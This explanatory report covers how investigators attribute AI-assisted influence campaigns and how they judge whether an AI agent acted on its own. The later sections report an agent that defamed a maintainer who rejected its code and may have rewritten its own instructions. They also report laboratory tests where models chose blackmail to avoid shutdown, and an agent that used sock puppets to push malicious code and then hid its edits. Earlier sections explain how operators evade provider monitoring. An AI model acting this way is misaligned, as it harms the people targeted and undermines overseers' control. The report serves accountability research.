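Prompts can lead investigators to deception that involved no AI. In August 2026, OpenAI followed links in machine-written social media posts to the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank with copied articles. OpenAI's models hadn't written anything on the institute's website, so investigators had to look for clues in the published text. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call this alliance the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. The author probably wrote in one of those languages and used a machine translator that left the word unchanged.

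The prompts showed other connections. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their posts. A channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The odd English alone could have been an innocent foreigner's mistake, but the operator's requests made that much less likely.

Reporters could check some of this themselves. One of the institute's listed authors told Fortune (2026) that she hadn't known the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Fortune searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found that the site had published nothing before October 2025. The institute denied that it was illegitimate. OpenAI couldn't determine how the Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented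 the institute at conferences.

In October, work reports that the operators had prepared with ChatGPT exposed the Social Research Center, the fake Latin American think tank whose staff apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. The reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, so OpenAI thought the operators likely controlled the centre and weren't just observing it or working there (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Many of the centre's articles contained original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Neither a plagiarism check nor a test for machine-written text would have flagged those articles.

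But people exaggerate when they report to their bosses, and some of these operatives claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a claim with more outside support. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to coverage of it. Public sources confirmed the event and the reaction, but not necessarily the operatives' role in arranging the event.

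OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, the October report on the centre, also covers an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles. An editor would have dealt with what seemed to be one competent freelancer, while OpenAI could connect all seven to the same group of users. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a contractor's work but could not identify one.

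Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write articles authentic enough for real outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. He said the Russians had used AI as a shortcut in their office work, which helped get them caught. Someone who wanted to discredit an AI regulator in the trade press could use AI to write articles, as the Iranians did, without using ChatGPT for office work.

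### Operators whom providers miss

When an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer has no record of its use. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that China's "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. In its June report, OpenAI calls it ironic that people used American AI to attack American AI, and says it can't determine why they did. The groups that The New York Times described ran agents on open-weight models, so they would not have appeared in the records of OpenAI or any similar provider.

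Published cases come only from people who chose a monitored service. They probably overrepresent careless operators, who write about their employers and describe their own news as fake. A well-informed campaign against AI researchers would have an extra reason to avoid these services, because its targets might work for the companies that run them.

Other operators divide the work among several companies' tools. The Bangladeshi network used Claude to write descriptions of images that Claude couldn't produce, so another company's model probably made the images. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT for some content and tried to make videos with other companies' tools. In July 2026, according to Lautman, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that a Russian influence network called Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices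 didn't connect those accounts to the false think tank in Latin America.

If a campaign uses several companies' models, each company may see only a fragment that looks harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. Companies can share information, but a company is unlikely to warn others about a customer who has only asked for a translation. If it did so routinely, it would report many innocent people.

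Investigators might also suspect an innocent customer if an influence operator used a stolen account. Anthropic found that hackers had used a stolen key (the code that gives a customer's software access to a model) for about three weeks. It also found a seller of discounted Claude access who harvested buyers' login details. The language and vocabulary in prompts are easy to fake as well, although this would help an operator only if the provider found the account and believed what it read.

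### Evidence from an interested party

OpenAI's June report includes screenshots of posts on X, but it describes the prompts and work reports without reproducing them. X has apparently suspended all the accounts that quoted the unrelated person's post, so a reader can't easily repeat that check either. For several of its cases, Anthropic lists websites, account names and other technical clues. Outsiders can use these to test whether a network exists, but the conversations that revealed its purpose remain private.

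Providers also decide which campaigns the public hears about. Anthropic says it chose to report its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Nobody can infer from them how many campaigns there are, which countries run the most, or whether critics of AI companies are more likely to be targets than the companies are.

OpenAI had a stake in the June cases both because it needs data centres and because some of the accounts were attacking its own product. Its report mixes evidence with political advocacy, describing AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and stating that publishing the findings will help others resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that China had tried to interfere in an existing debate but that "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded". His statement is more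 credible than the report's political language because it made the threat look smaller.

Outside sceptics mostly questioned the importance of the accounts, not their existence. In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Linvill said of Chinese efforts against American data centres, "We haven't found much." He said that China's bot networks were not posting much about the subject and that its state media preferred to promote Chinese data centres. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, because real people already held these opinions. He was talking about Chinese activity on the subject in general and had not re-examined OpenAI's evidence.

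Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, called the campaigns in OpenAI's report "ineffective bot farms". He cited polls in which American voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby, and 71% were opposed in May 2026. He attributed the change to American media coverage, social media and ordinary disputes over land. The polls can't show what caused the change, but a few accounts with almost no readers are a very poor explanation for it.

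Another objection appears in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), which adds that the campaign "used facts that happen to be true". The operators did link to genuine reporting, but they deceived readers about who was speaking.

Some investors had already made much stronger claims than OpenAI. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local groups were working for the Chinese government. He said millions of dollars were involved, but WNYC reports that one of the groups, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards argues that opponents become easier to dismiss once somebody ties them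 to a foreign power. People who read only the headline of a careful report on a tiny campaign can use it to dismiss opponents in this way.

Richards mainly criticises the threat-intelligence company Alethea for grouping fabricated posts with foreign outlets' republication of accurate American journalism. Alethea told him that its analysis did not attempt to measure impact, but it had warned that the activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if left unchecked. OpenAI had better evidence on one point, because it could show that the people posing as Americans were writing their prompts in Chinese. Neither company showed that foreign posts had changed anyone's mind about a data centre.

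A provider would face a harder conflict if the campaign's sponsor were an ally. If Acutus used an OpenAI model, which nobody has established, OpenAI might hold the instructions behind "Michael Chen" and details of the customer who wrote them. Publishing those records could embarrass a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund. Anthropic would also be tempted to stay quiet if a contractor for Public First, the rival group with financial ties to Anthropic, used Claude to smear an opponent of AI regulation. If either company published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had found no campaign, had never looked for one, or had found one and not disclosed it.

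## How is a campaign traced to the people who paid for it?

If the companies that run the models publish nothing, other investigators have to attribute the campaign, which means making a reasoned judgement about who is responsible and stating how confident they are. They can often trace fake accounts to the firm that runs them, but identifying that firm's client usually takes a contract, an invoice or an insider.

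### The evidence and who holds it

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) divides the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as the address an account connects from or the owner of a web domain. Behavioural evidence is how the accounts act, including when they post and whom they promote. Contextual evidence covers the content, its political setting and who benefits. Before naming anyone, investigators also make a legal and ethical assessment, which affects how they word an accusation and whether they publish it.

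| Evidence | In public sources | In company records | In government secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain owners, business ties | Sign-up and connection data | Intercepted messages, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting times, shares, follows | The same, plus private accounts and groups | Informants, money trails |
| Contextual | Content, language, who benefits | Earlier takedowns with suspected links | Secret assessments of foreign governments |

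In a hacking case, technical evidence can usually show at least that somebody broke in. Influence operations take place in public debate, where real people join in and nobody needs to break a law. Pamment and Smith give the example of a Facebook group that a hostile actor created to promote a demonstration. Facebook removed it in 2018, after hundreds of real people had signed up to take part. An investigator could attribute the group to the hostile actor, but not the grievance that drew those people to it.

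Most public attributions depend on evidence that the public never sees. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports from 24 organisations and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited an outside attribution and ten added evidence to one. Researchers using public data alone made only 10% of the attributions. In one case, the network-analysis firm Graphika said that it could not verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. Several reports that name the same culprit may therefore all depend on one company's unpublished records. In AI policy, campaign groups and newsletters can similarly repeat one journalist's finding, so the number of independent investigations is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of articles.

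### Confidence and rival explanations

US intelligence agencies separate the probability of a conclusion from the quality of the evidence for it. In their reports, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, while "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes how good and well corroborated the sources are. An analyst could say with low confidence that a trade association is likely behind the accounts attacking Dr Okafor. The analyst would mean that this is the best explanation of limited evidence and that one new document might change the assessment.

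Vague descriptions of a government's involvement cause as much trouble as vague probabilities. Pamment and Smith complain that phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" leave readers unsure what a government actually did. They point to Jason Healey's "Spectrum of State Responsibility", a scale that runs from governments that try to stop an attack to governments that carry it out themselves.

A similar scale would help in assessing companies, which might order an attack, pay for it unknowingly, or find out and do nothing. Obsolete quotes Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, who understood that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, could shut down the industry super PAC Leading the Future in its current form. If Page is right, Lehane bears some responsibility for what the group continues to do, but that wouldn't mean he ordered or knew about any of it.

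The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised a procedure for choosing between explanations. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst disregards evidence that fits every explanation equally well, however striking it looks. The procedure guards against confirmation bias, which Palmertz, writing in *The Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, considers an acute risk when analysts already expect interference. He also warns of perception hacking, in which an operation benefits from people's belief that manipulation is everywhere.

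Pamment and Smith consider it useful to ask who benefits from a campaign, but point out that an operator can design one to look like somebody else's work. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024), which builds on their framework, combines contextual and behavioural evidence to determine which actor might gain from an operation.

### Why the trail breaks before it reaches the sponsor

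A sponsor usually hires an agency rather than running fake accounts itself. The agency hires a vendor, and the vendor finds people or software to do the posting. Each may know only the next one in the chain, so their denials can all be true.

| Participant | What it may know | What it can truthfully deny |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | It gave money for political advocacy | Paying for any accounts |
| Sponsor | It hired an agency for "digital outreach" | Knowing which vendors the agency used |
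| Agency | It bought a number of posts or views | Writing the posts or running the accounts |
| Vendor | It had an order from the agency | Any contact with the sponsor |
| Account holder | There was a script and a fee | Knowing who the client was |

Leading the Future's statement that a vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge is the sort of denial that the second row describes.

The uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure of each of four links: accounts to vendor, vendor to agency, agency to sponsor, and sponsor to donor. If the doubts are independent, the whole chain has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of being right, so the accusation against the donor is probably wrong even though each link is likely.

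A network that defended the chipmaker Nvidia shows how far investigators can trace a campaign using public evidence. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, by Tyler Johnston, describes more than 400 apparent sock puppets. They had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025, mostly about export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls. Others insulted members of Congress and attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

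After a damaging news story about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, six of the accounts defended him by making the same point in nearly the same words. Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business, but he did not establish who the client was. Nvidia told him that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source.

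Nvidia is the obvious beneficiary, but its shareholders, chip dealers and Chinese customers would gain too. A public relations firm could also have bought the posts without telling Nvidia. The accounts also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's civil war. They therefore look like accounts for hire, so their earlier posts are weak evidence of who is paying now.

### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

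In June 2026 Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, connected two seemingly opposed anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as an extreme example of them.

According to a description quoted in Obsolete, one of John Doomer's posts responded to a warning about AI with an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Another compared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts. The account called supporters of AI "assimilated" and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. It also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage the cooling systems of their data centres.

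The rifle post appeared two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, so whoever wrote it wasn't exploiting that attack. After the attack, industry figures including Lehane blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If somebody in the super PAC's circle ran John Doomer, they were producing the kind of rhetoric their own side later condemned.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that people affiliated with the super PAC were almost the only ones amplifying the content. It names Leading the Future's leader, Josh Vlasto, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so its summary is not neutral, but anyone can check the shares on X.

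| Evidence in the published accounts | Innocent explanation to exclude | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The super PAC's affiliates amplified the content | They enjoyed the mockery, and shared the violent posts to embarrass their opponents | Messages showing that they knew who ran the accounts |
| The content attacked lawmakers and advocates who wanted stricter AI oversight | Many unpaid supporters of the industry dislike the same people | An instruction that named the targets |
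| John Doomer used the kind of language that the super PAC's associates blamed for the attack on Altman | A real extremist or an unpaid satirist wrote it | Login records showing that one operator ran both accounts |
| Build American AI has paid for other covert messages | Those deals went through other vendors and had nothing to do with the accounts | A contract or invoice for the accounts |

Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project mentions any of the items in the right-hand column in its account of the findings. The findings they describe support the claim that people around the super PAC promoted anonymous and offensive accounts. They are weaker evidence that Build American AI ran those accounts, and much weaker evidence that anyone paid for threats of violence.

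Later reports nevertheless described the link more definitely. Obsolete wrote that Lorenz and Johnston had "connected" Build American AI to the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project wrote of accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, but stated in its headline that Leading the Future was funding false-flag calls for violence.

The best-known replies from the accused parties were about other matters and came before the accusation about the two X accounts, so it would be unfair to present them as evasive answers to it. In May, OpenAI told WIRED, in response to a story about paid influencers, that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Leading the Future's statement about an unnamed vendor was about Acutus. Obsolete quotes no reply from either organisation about the X accounts and says that OpenAI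 did not answer its questions.

### Accounts that pose as the other side

A false-flag account is made to look as if it belongs to the people it is meant to harm. Suppose someone posts a picture of a rifle from an anonymous account that claims to support Dr Okafor and the audit bill. The poster could be a sincere extremist, an unpaid opponent who is joking, or somebody paid to discredit the bill. Any of the three might post that picture, so it doesn't help to tell which one did.

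The investigator then notices that only opponents of the bill share the account's posts, and later she finds an invoice for running the account. To update her estimate, she multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. All the starting numbers are invented.

| Explanation | At first | Chance that only opponents share the posts | After seeing who shares them | Chance of finding an invoice | After finding the invoice |
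|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere extremist | 80% | 10% | 55% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Unpaid opponent | 18% | 30% | 37% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Paid to discredit the bill | 2% | 60% | 8% | 30% | 96% |

The sharing pattern raises the probability of a paid false flag from 2% to 8%. It is still a poor bet, because opponents of any movement enjoy passing round its worst posts. The invoice changes the answer because it would hardly ever exist if nobody had paid. (The 0.1% allows for a forgery or a misunderstanding.)

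Because a campaign may be a false flag, knowing who benefits from it is almost useless by itself. Sincere extremists also damage their own side, so a movement could use this test to disown every embarrassing member as a plant. The Tech Oversight Project reports that the anonymous content included memes that mocked the industry's critics with pictures of people with Down syndrome. Those memes became a liability for the super PAC. Someone who judged only by who gained could argue that an AI safety campaigner had run "Doomers are dumb" to make the industry look cruel, but there is no evidence for that.

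Such an account can also mislead journalists and researchers. A journalist might include John Doomer's posts in a collection meant to show how radical AI critics have become, and a researcher might count them when measuring threats against AI companies. Both would need to leave out accounts whose owners they can't identify, or at least report their results with and without those accounts.

### When real people carry the message

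Lorenz learned of Build American AI's influencer campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. No test for machine-written text or fake accounts would have exposed the campaign, because the people in the videos were real.

The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) includes extracts from her WIRED article. According to the extracts, the deals included $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Build American AI supplied sample lines in the voice of a worried parent, ending "I'm Team USA!!!" According to a briefing document, the group wanted to move beyond left-leaning lifestyle and family influencers to political commentators and business figures. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to stress "why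 beating China is so important".

Two influencers who mainly post about family life published videos in favour of building AI in America, one of them to 412,000 followers. They labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. Viewers therefore knew that somebody had paid, which most covert campaigns don't disclose, but couldn't take the sponsor's interests into account.

The offer and the documents identify the client, the price, the intended audience and the message the client wanted, which no analysis of the videos could do. They don't prove that the influencers were insincere, since a mother in Virginia may well want her country to lead in AI and also be glad of the money. They also don't show that the videos changed anyone's mind.

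That sort of evidence was missing for the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would block exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, criticised the bill in suspiciously similar posts. Johnston (2026) asked in the headline of *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* whether somebody was paying them, but according to the article's summary, the similarities only "hint at" a coordinated effort.

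That caution was right. The similarities make it unlikely that a dozen people independently came up with the same complaints in the same week, but similar wording could have resulted from the influencers copying one another, an ally in Washington sending round talking points, or a client paying.

Parscale's business connections are a reason to ask about payment. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Influenceable, an influencer agency, advertised a partnership with Campaign Nucleus, a company Parscale had developed. But a partnership years earlier doesn't show that either company had anything to do with posts about a chip bill.

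Links can provide better evidence than wording. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that had apparently gone through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. More than 80 influencers on X had taken part. Dowdell identified the firm from several separate traces:

- The influencers' shortened links briefly passed through another address, mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign. Many of the pages they led to recorded "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.
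- In 2021 the same address had handled links from a domain that WIRED later identified as Urban Legend's. One influencer who used those links had confirmed to WIRED that he or she worked for the firm.
- An archived copy of the firm's web application from December 2023 contained its terms for influencers. The firm promised fees for "conversions", meaning that it paid when followers clicked, signed up or did something else that it could track.

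Together, these are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and good evidence that it paid the influencers. The clients' identities are much less certain. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Four of the five promoted articles from the website Trending Politics carried a "Sponsored" label. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to the Trump adviser David Sacks, but someone else could have paid to spread them.

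It would have been hard to identify the clients from the content of the promoted articles. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", although OpenAI's president is a major donor to Build American AI's parent network. Three took a cautious or pro-safety position. Urban Legend appears to work for clients with conflicting aims, so the name on one advertisement identifies only that advertisement's client. The firm declined to comment.

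For its article on influencers who warn about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer contacted two major backers of the AI safety movement. Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, declined to comment, and the investor Jaan Tallinn did not reply. Neither response is evidence that they had paid anyone to post, just as Urban Legend's silence, on the other side of the debate, does not identify its clients.

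### What American records show, and where they stop

The United States publishes a lot of information about political money, but Congress wrote the disclosure rules for election campaigns, lobbyists and foreign agents, and they don't always cover a payment for posts about an AI bill.

| Record | What it shows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission reports | A super PAC's donors and the firms it pays | Usually at the first firm, without its subcontractors |
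| Federal lobbying reports | Who pays lobbyists to contact officials, how much and on which issues | At direct lobbying; they don't cover appeals to the public |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Total income, grants and the best-paid contractors | At the donors' names, which advocacy groups can keep private |
| Foreign-agent registrations | An agent's foreign client, fees and political material | At American clients, and at agents who don't register |
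| State company registers | That a company exists and where to send legal papers | Often at the owners' names |

Build American AI can use several of these gaps at once. It is a nonprofit, so it doesn't have to name its donors. A video about competition with China doesn't mention a candidate or lobby an official, so it normally wouldn't appear in election or lobbying reports. Many months after the campaign, a tax return might show a large payment to an agency, but not which influencers the agency hired.

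People on the left use the same gaps. Briefly's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolled Democrat Influencers In Secret* quotes a speaker explaining the advantage of one such arrangement: "Your names aren't showing up on, like, reports filed with the FEC." The article is about money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which funds left-of-centre causes and received nearly two-thirds of its 2023 revenue from four anonymous donors.

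Company registers reveal even less. The Texas Tribune found that Influenceable had registered at a one-storey building in Delaware that some 300,000 corporations have used as an address. They include Google, Apple and Walmart, so the address isn't suspicious, but it doesn't help identify a client.

Records can still reveal relationships that a group doesn't advertise. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that Targeted Victory, the Republican consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, set up a nonprofit called American Resolve, which sent most of its money back to Targeted Victory. These payments show who profited from the nonprofit, but they don't connect the money to any particular article or account.

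Prosecutors can trace funding further because they can search homes and seize records. In September 2024, about thirty FBI agents arrived at the Nashville home of Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, who ran Tenet Media, a company that published political videos. The agents took the pair's electronic devices, and the government froze their bank accounts, Columbia Journalism Review reported. An indictment made public the same day alleged that Russia had secretly been running the company.

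Prosecutors in that case had a foreign sponsor. An American company that secretly paid American commentators to attack an AI bill might not break any federal registration law, and the FBI would have no grounds to search anyone's home without a suspected crime.

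## How could we tell that an AI system acted on its own?

Tracing payments leads to a sponsor only if somebody ordered the campaign. If an AI agent picked its own target, nobody was invoiced for the attack, and the bill for the agent's computing shows only who ran it. Investigators then need to know what people told the agent, and when.

An agent's attack can be directed, negligent or unprompted. It is directed if a person asked for it, or foresaw and approved it. It is negligent if nobody asked for it but the operator gave the agent combative instructions or ignored obvious risks. It is unprompted if the agent had an ordinary task and nothing in its instructions encouraged hostility. The boundary between negligent and unprompted is blurred, because an operator who assigns an ordinary task may still choose to leave the agent alone for days.

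### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the code. AI agents had been flooding projects like this with poor contributions, so matplotlib required each change to involve a person who understood it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request.

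The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh on its own blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that it went through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent accused him of acting out of insecurity and prejudice. A second post listed what the agent had learned from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

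Shambaugh was enforcing a rule about what AI agents may do without a person involved, and the article attacked his character for doing so. He doesn't regulate AI, and the agent was apparently trying to get one change accepted, not to weaken AI policy. But an official who refuses a permit, or a safety researcher who advises against releasing a model, could similarly obstruct an agent's task. Such people usually have a longer public record than a volunteer programmer, so an agent would have more material for an attack.

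The attack also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh informally estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story about the affair that included AI-fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later retracted it.

### What outsiders could find out

MJ Rathbun was built with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer for days at a time. No company controls these agents centrally, but this one did its work on GitHub, a code-sharing site that shows when an account acts.

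A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to collect this data. According to a follow-up post on The Shamblog, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own.

The agent's uninterrupted run is good evidence that no single person was typing every step. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, because an operator could have sent a one-line order in a few seconds without interrupting the run. The time of day didn't help either, because the agent often acted in response to other people, so its busiest hours probably reflected when American users were awake.

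The operator came forward anonymously after nearly a week. Their statement, which Shambaugh examined in another post on The Shamblog, described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. They said they mostly sent it very short messages and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it mentioned a comment on its code.

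The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing. The operator said that when the agent reported negative feedback, they told it only to be more professional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

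The operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled it. Their denial that they ordered the attack is weak evidence of innocence. If everyone who had not ordered such an attack would deny ordering it, and so would nine in ten of those who had, the denial would multiply the odds of innocence by only 1.1.

Differences in writing style suggest that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the operator's statement. The agent's posts had the bold type, headings, dashes and short lead-in questions typical of chatbots, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The statement also had curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, so the operator had probably written it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences don't show whether the person had told the model what to write about.

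### The instruction file

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun published its file, which matched a copy that the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacked the last several lines. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instructions to attack people and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

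An OpenClaw agent can rewrite this file, and the default version includes an invitation to do so. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. One line reads "Your a scientific programming God!", and writing "Your" for "You're" is a mistake more typical of a person than of a model, but other lines read like a chatbot's prose. The file could therefore have come from an operator who wanted a combative agent or from an agent that gradually made itself more combative.

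### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Problems with that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instruction, review or approval | 75% | The 59-hour run; research and long posts produced too quickly for a person; the instruction file; the operator's denial; an apology from the agent and no further attacks | A one-line order would also fit the run and the speed, and the operator had a reason to play down their role |
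| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator was anonymous, could message the agent at any time and left it running for six days afterwards; nobody else has the private logs | The operator had little reason to expect the post to attract attention, and did eventually come forward |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people were posing as agents elsewhere | The run and the speed are hard to explain without an agent |

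The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote the combative instructions and the possibility that the agent wrote them by editing its own file. Shambaugh did not give separate odds for the two. He thinks the truth is probably in between, with the operator writing several of the lines and then supervising the agent only loosely. In that case, the operator would have been negligent, and the agent would not have acted unprompted.

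These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was leaning this way before he had the activity data. His first post already said that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to do it. The long run, the speed and the chatbot style fit an autonomous attack and a directed one about equally, so under Heuer's procedure they count against a human impostor but do little to show whether a human directed the agent. Most of the remaining evidence comes from the operator and the agent, and neither is a reliable source.

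The agent said in a comment that its guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers had come after the attack. But the same comment said that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was the agent's own account. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on this comment. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its past actions whether or not it has any record of them.

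A possible profit motive also makes it harder to tell whether the agent acted on its own. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story started to spread. Shambaugh thinks this was probably done by opportunists with no connection to the operator.

He also argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the rest of us, since a personal attack is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is fair from the victim's point of view, but autonomy matters more to anyone deciding who was at fault. The operator is responsible for an attack they directed, while an unprompted one also raises questions about the model.

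### The logs that would have settled it

Four private records could have replaced most of this guesswork.

| Record | What it would show | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's messages to the agent, with times | Whether anyone requested, saw or approved the attack | The operator |
| Earlier versions of SOUL.md | Who added the combative lines, and when | The operator |
| The agent's log of its searches, drafts and commands | What set off the article | The operator |
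| The request that made a model write the article | The instructions and recent messages that the model received | The model's provider, if it had one |

The provider's record could be especially useful. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so software such as OpenClaw has to send it the relevant instructions and recent conversation each time. One stored request might therefore contain both the instruction file as it stood that night and any order to attack Shambaugh. The provider's record would also be a check on the operator's logs, which the operator could edit before publishing.

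But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so an investigator would first have to identify which model wrote the article. If it was an open-weight model on the operator's own machine, no provider would have a record. The operator has since deleted the virtual machine and the server that the agent used, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Unless the operator kept copies, the first three records are probably gone.

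### Laboratory tests, and a case with transcripts

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models had already acted against people who obstructed them. The models worked as agents in invented scenarios, and some learned that they were about to be shut down. Some threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to prevent the shutdown. Others leaked confidential information or took actions that would have killed someone. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests showed that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

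The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case with much better evidence than MJ Rathbun's. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, during a hacking exercise on a simulated network in July 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used these sock puppets to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

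This was a small influence operation, with a set of fake people, a hidden purpose and an audience of one. AISI had the transcripts, so it could read what its staff had asked for and didn't have to infer it from details such as apostrophes. Staff had told the agent to solve the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

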